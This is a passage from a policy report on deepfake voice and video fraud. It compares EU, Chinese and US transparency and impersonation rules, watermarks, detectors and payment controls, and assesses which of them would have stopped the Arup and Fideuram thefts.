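- Providers of generators must mark artificial audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read.
- Deployers, meaning those who use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, must disclose deepfakes.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission interprets the EU's AI transparency rules as requiring AI agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The second disclosure may matter more for fraud. Many participants in the ViKing experiment gave information to a caller they had apparently recognised as a machine, but they might not have done so if it had disclosed that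 it was acting for a stranger.

A cloned voice in a fraudulent call easily meets the definition of a deepfake, regardless of the deployer's intention. But a fraudster won't label it, and the maximum fine for companies, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, is unlikely to deter a gang already risking prison. The duties will mainly affect honest companies, including those whose services criminals misuse.

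Open weights weaken the duty to mark AI-generated content. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* says the guidelines keep open-source AI systems within Article 50 but distinguish them from components such as models. A free voice-cloning app therefore has to mark its output, but model files alone probably don't fall under the duty. Criminals can run those files with their own scripts, or remove the marking step from an open-source app.

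The duty may also not apply to a foreign provider, because incidental or unauthorised use of its output in the EU doesn't by itself make the provider subject to the law. The accompanying code of practice doesn't fill these gaps. It is voluntary and adds no obligations, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

Since September 2025, mainland China has required AI-generated content to carry labels that people can see or hear, and hidden ones in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content. Online platforms must look for these labels and warn users about suspected AI content. A service may supply a file without the visible or audible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but the service must keep a record for at least six months, which could help investigators find a careless fraudster.

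Earlier Chinese rules, in force since January 2023, also require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. Neither set of rules controls what a criminal does with a downloaded model on his own computer. Hong Kong, where the Arup theft took place, also has a separate legal system.

### American rules on robocalls and impersonation

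In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. That law generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent before using an artificial or recorded voice. The ruling gives authorities a clear basis for acting against mass calls that use AI-generated voices, and against phone companies that knowingly carry them.

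The 1991 law fits the large thefts less well. A person who speaks live through a voice converter isn't obviously using an "artificial" voice as the law means it, and a WhatsApp call may not count as a telephone call. The choice of generator makes no legal difference, but a criminal who uses an open one leaves no customer record at a voice company, so investigators have to trace him through the phone network or the money.

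The FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, prohibits posing as a business or government agency and allows the FTC to seek refunds and civil penalties. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* reports that identifAI, a company that sells deepfake detection, wants firms to urgently align with the rule. But the rule applies to the impersonator, so a company's own compliance doesn't protect it from fraudsters who break the rule.

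The FTC's impersonation rule, as it took effect, doesn't cover a caller who poses only as someone's grandchild. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, and to suppliers who know or have reason to know that customers will use their product for impersonation. The supplier provision could have put pressure on voice-cloning services with weak checks. It would be much harder to apply to someone who published a free model and doesn't know who downloaded it.

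### Consent checks, watermarks and detectors

A fraudster can avoid voice-cloning companies' consent checks by using an open model, a weakness the EU's marking duty shares. The fraudster can also use an open model to fake the spoken consent statement.

A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to sound or images so that software can recognise them later. Unlike metadata, it is part of the content, so it can survive when someone plays the recording into a call. But compression and background noise may damage it, and it only helps if someone at the other end checks for it. Users of open software can often delete the watermarking step from the code, so a missing watermark is not evidence that a voice is real.

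Automatic detectors look for signs of AI without relying on a mark, so a criminal can't defeat them just by choosing an open generator. But he can test his clips on the detector first, or pick a generator it wasn't trained to recognise. Detectors also do much worse outside the laboratory. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues ran leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. A standard measure of accuracy fell by 50% for video and 48% for audio compared with earlier test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

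Even a good detector, like a human listener, produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. If one call in 10,000 to a finance department used a cloned voice, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, staff would get about 100 false alarms for each cloned call. This might be tolerable if an alarm only prompted someone to check a payment request, but not if it cut off the call.

### Payment controls

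In a callback, the employee who receives a request calls the supposed sender on a number from the company's records. It doesn't matter how good the clone was or which model produced it, because the employee doesn't have to judge the voice. A callback fails if the employee uses a number from the fraudulent message, if criminals have taken over the real person's phone, or if the employee is too afraid of the boss to call.

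Under separate approval, one person prepares a transfer and another has to release it. This helps only if the second person checks the request independently. If both rely on the same fake meeting, the second approval adds no evidence that the request is genuine.

These controls also work against criminals who use no AI. The Singapore firm that paid after a WhatsApp call from a supposed chairman could have phoned the real chairman to check, whether or not the caller had cloned his voice.

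### The Arup and Fideuram thefts

The table shows what would probably have happened if each measure had been in place. These are inferences from the published accounts, not findings by police or either company, and they assume the criminals could get an open generator.

| Measure | Arup | Fideuram |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud category for frontier models | Probably not | Probably not |
| Labels, watermarks or consent checks | Probably not | Probably not |
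| Robocall or impersonation rules | Probably not | Probably not |
| Automatic detector | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Callback on a known number | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Separate approval | Probably, if the second person checked independently | Only if staff could challenge the chairman |
| Delay on large payments to new accounts | Probably some of the loss | Probably much of the loss |

At Arup, the employee was suspicious of the first message and discovered the fraud once he contacted head office. A call to the real finance chief before the first transfer would probably have prevented the whole loss. The video meeting felt like a check, but the fraudsters had arranged it. A second approver could have questioned any of the 15 transfers, but might also have been deceived if the fraudsters had invited that person to the meeting.

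A frontier developer could at most have refused to write the messages or the finance chief's short speech. Labels would have required the criminals to cooperate. A detector might have flagged the recorded faces, but it would have had to work on compressed meeting video, and few companies would have had one in January 2024.

At Fideuram, the fraudsters provided false confirmation through a call from someone posing as a lawyer. The chairman knew the real lawyer and could presumably have reached Intesa's chief executive too. A call to either on a known number would probably have ended the fraud. The rules on disclosing deepfakes didn't yet apply in February 2026, and the criminals would have ignored them anyway.

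Separate approval looks weaker here than at Arup, because other employees were already involved. The chairman told his finance department to arrange the transfers, so their instruction came from the real chairman, who believed the request behind it was genuine. They could have stopped the payments only if the bank's rules required them to verify that request and allowed them to refuse him.

Delaying the transfers might have been more reliable. Reuters' sources said Fideuram quickly detected irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped recover more than half of the money. If the bank had held large first payments to new foreign accounts for a day or two, its staff might have noticed the same irregularities while all the money was still in Italy.
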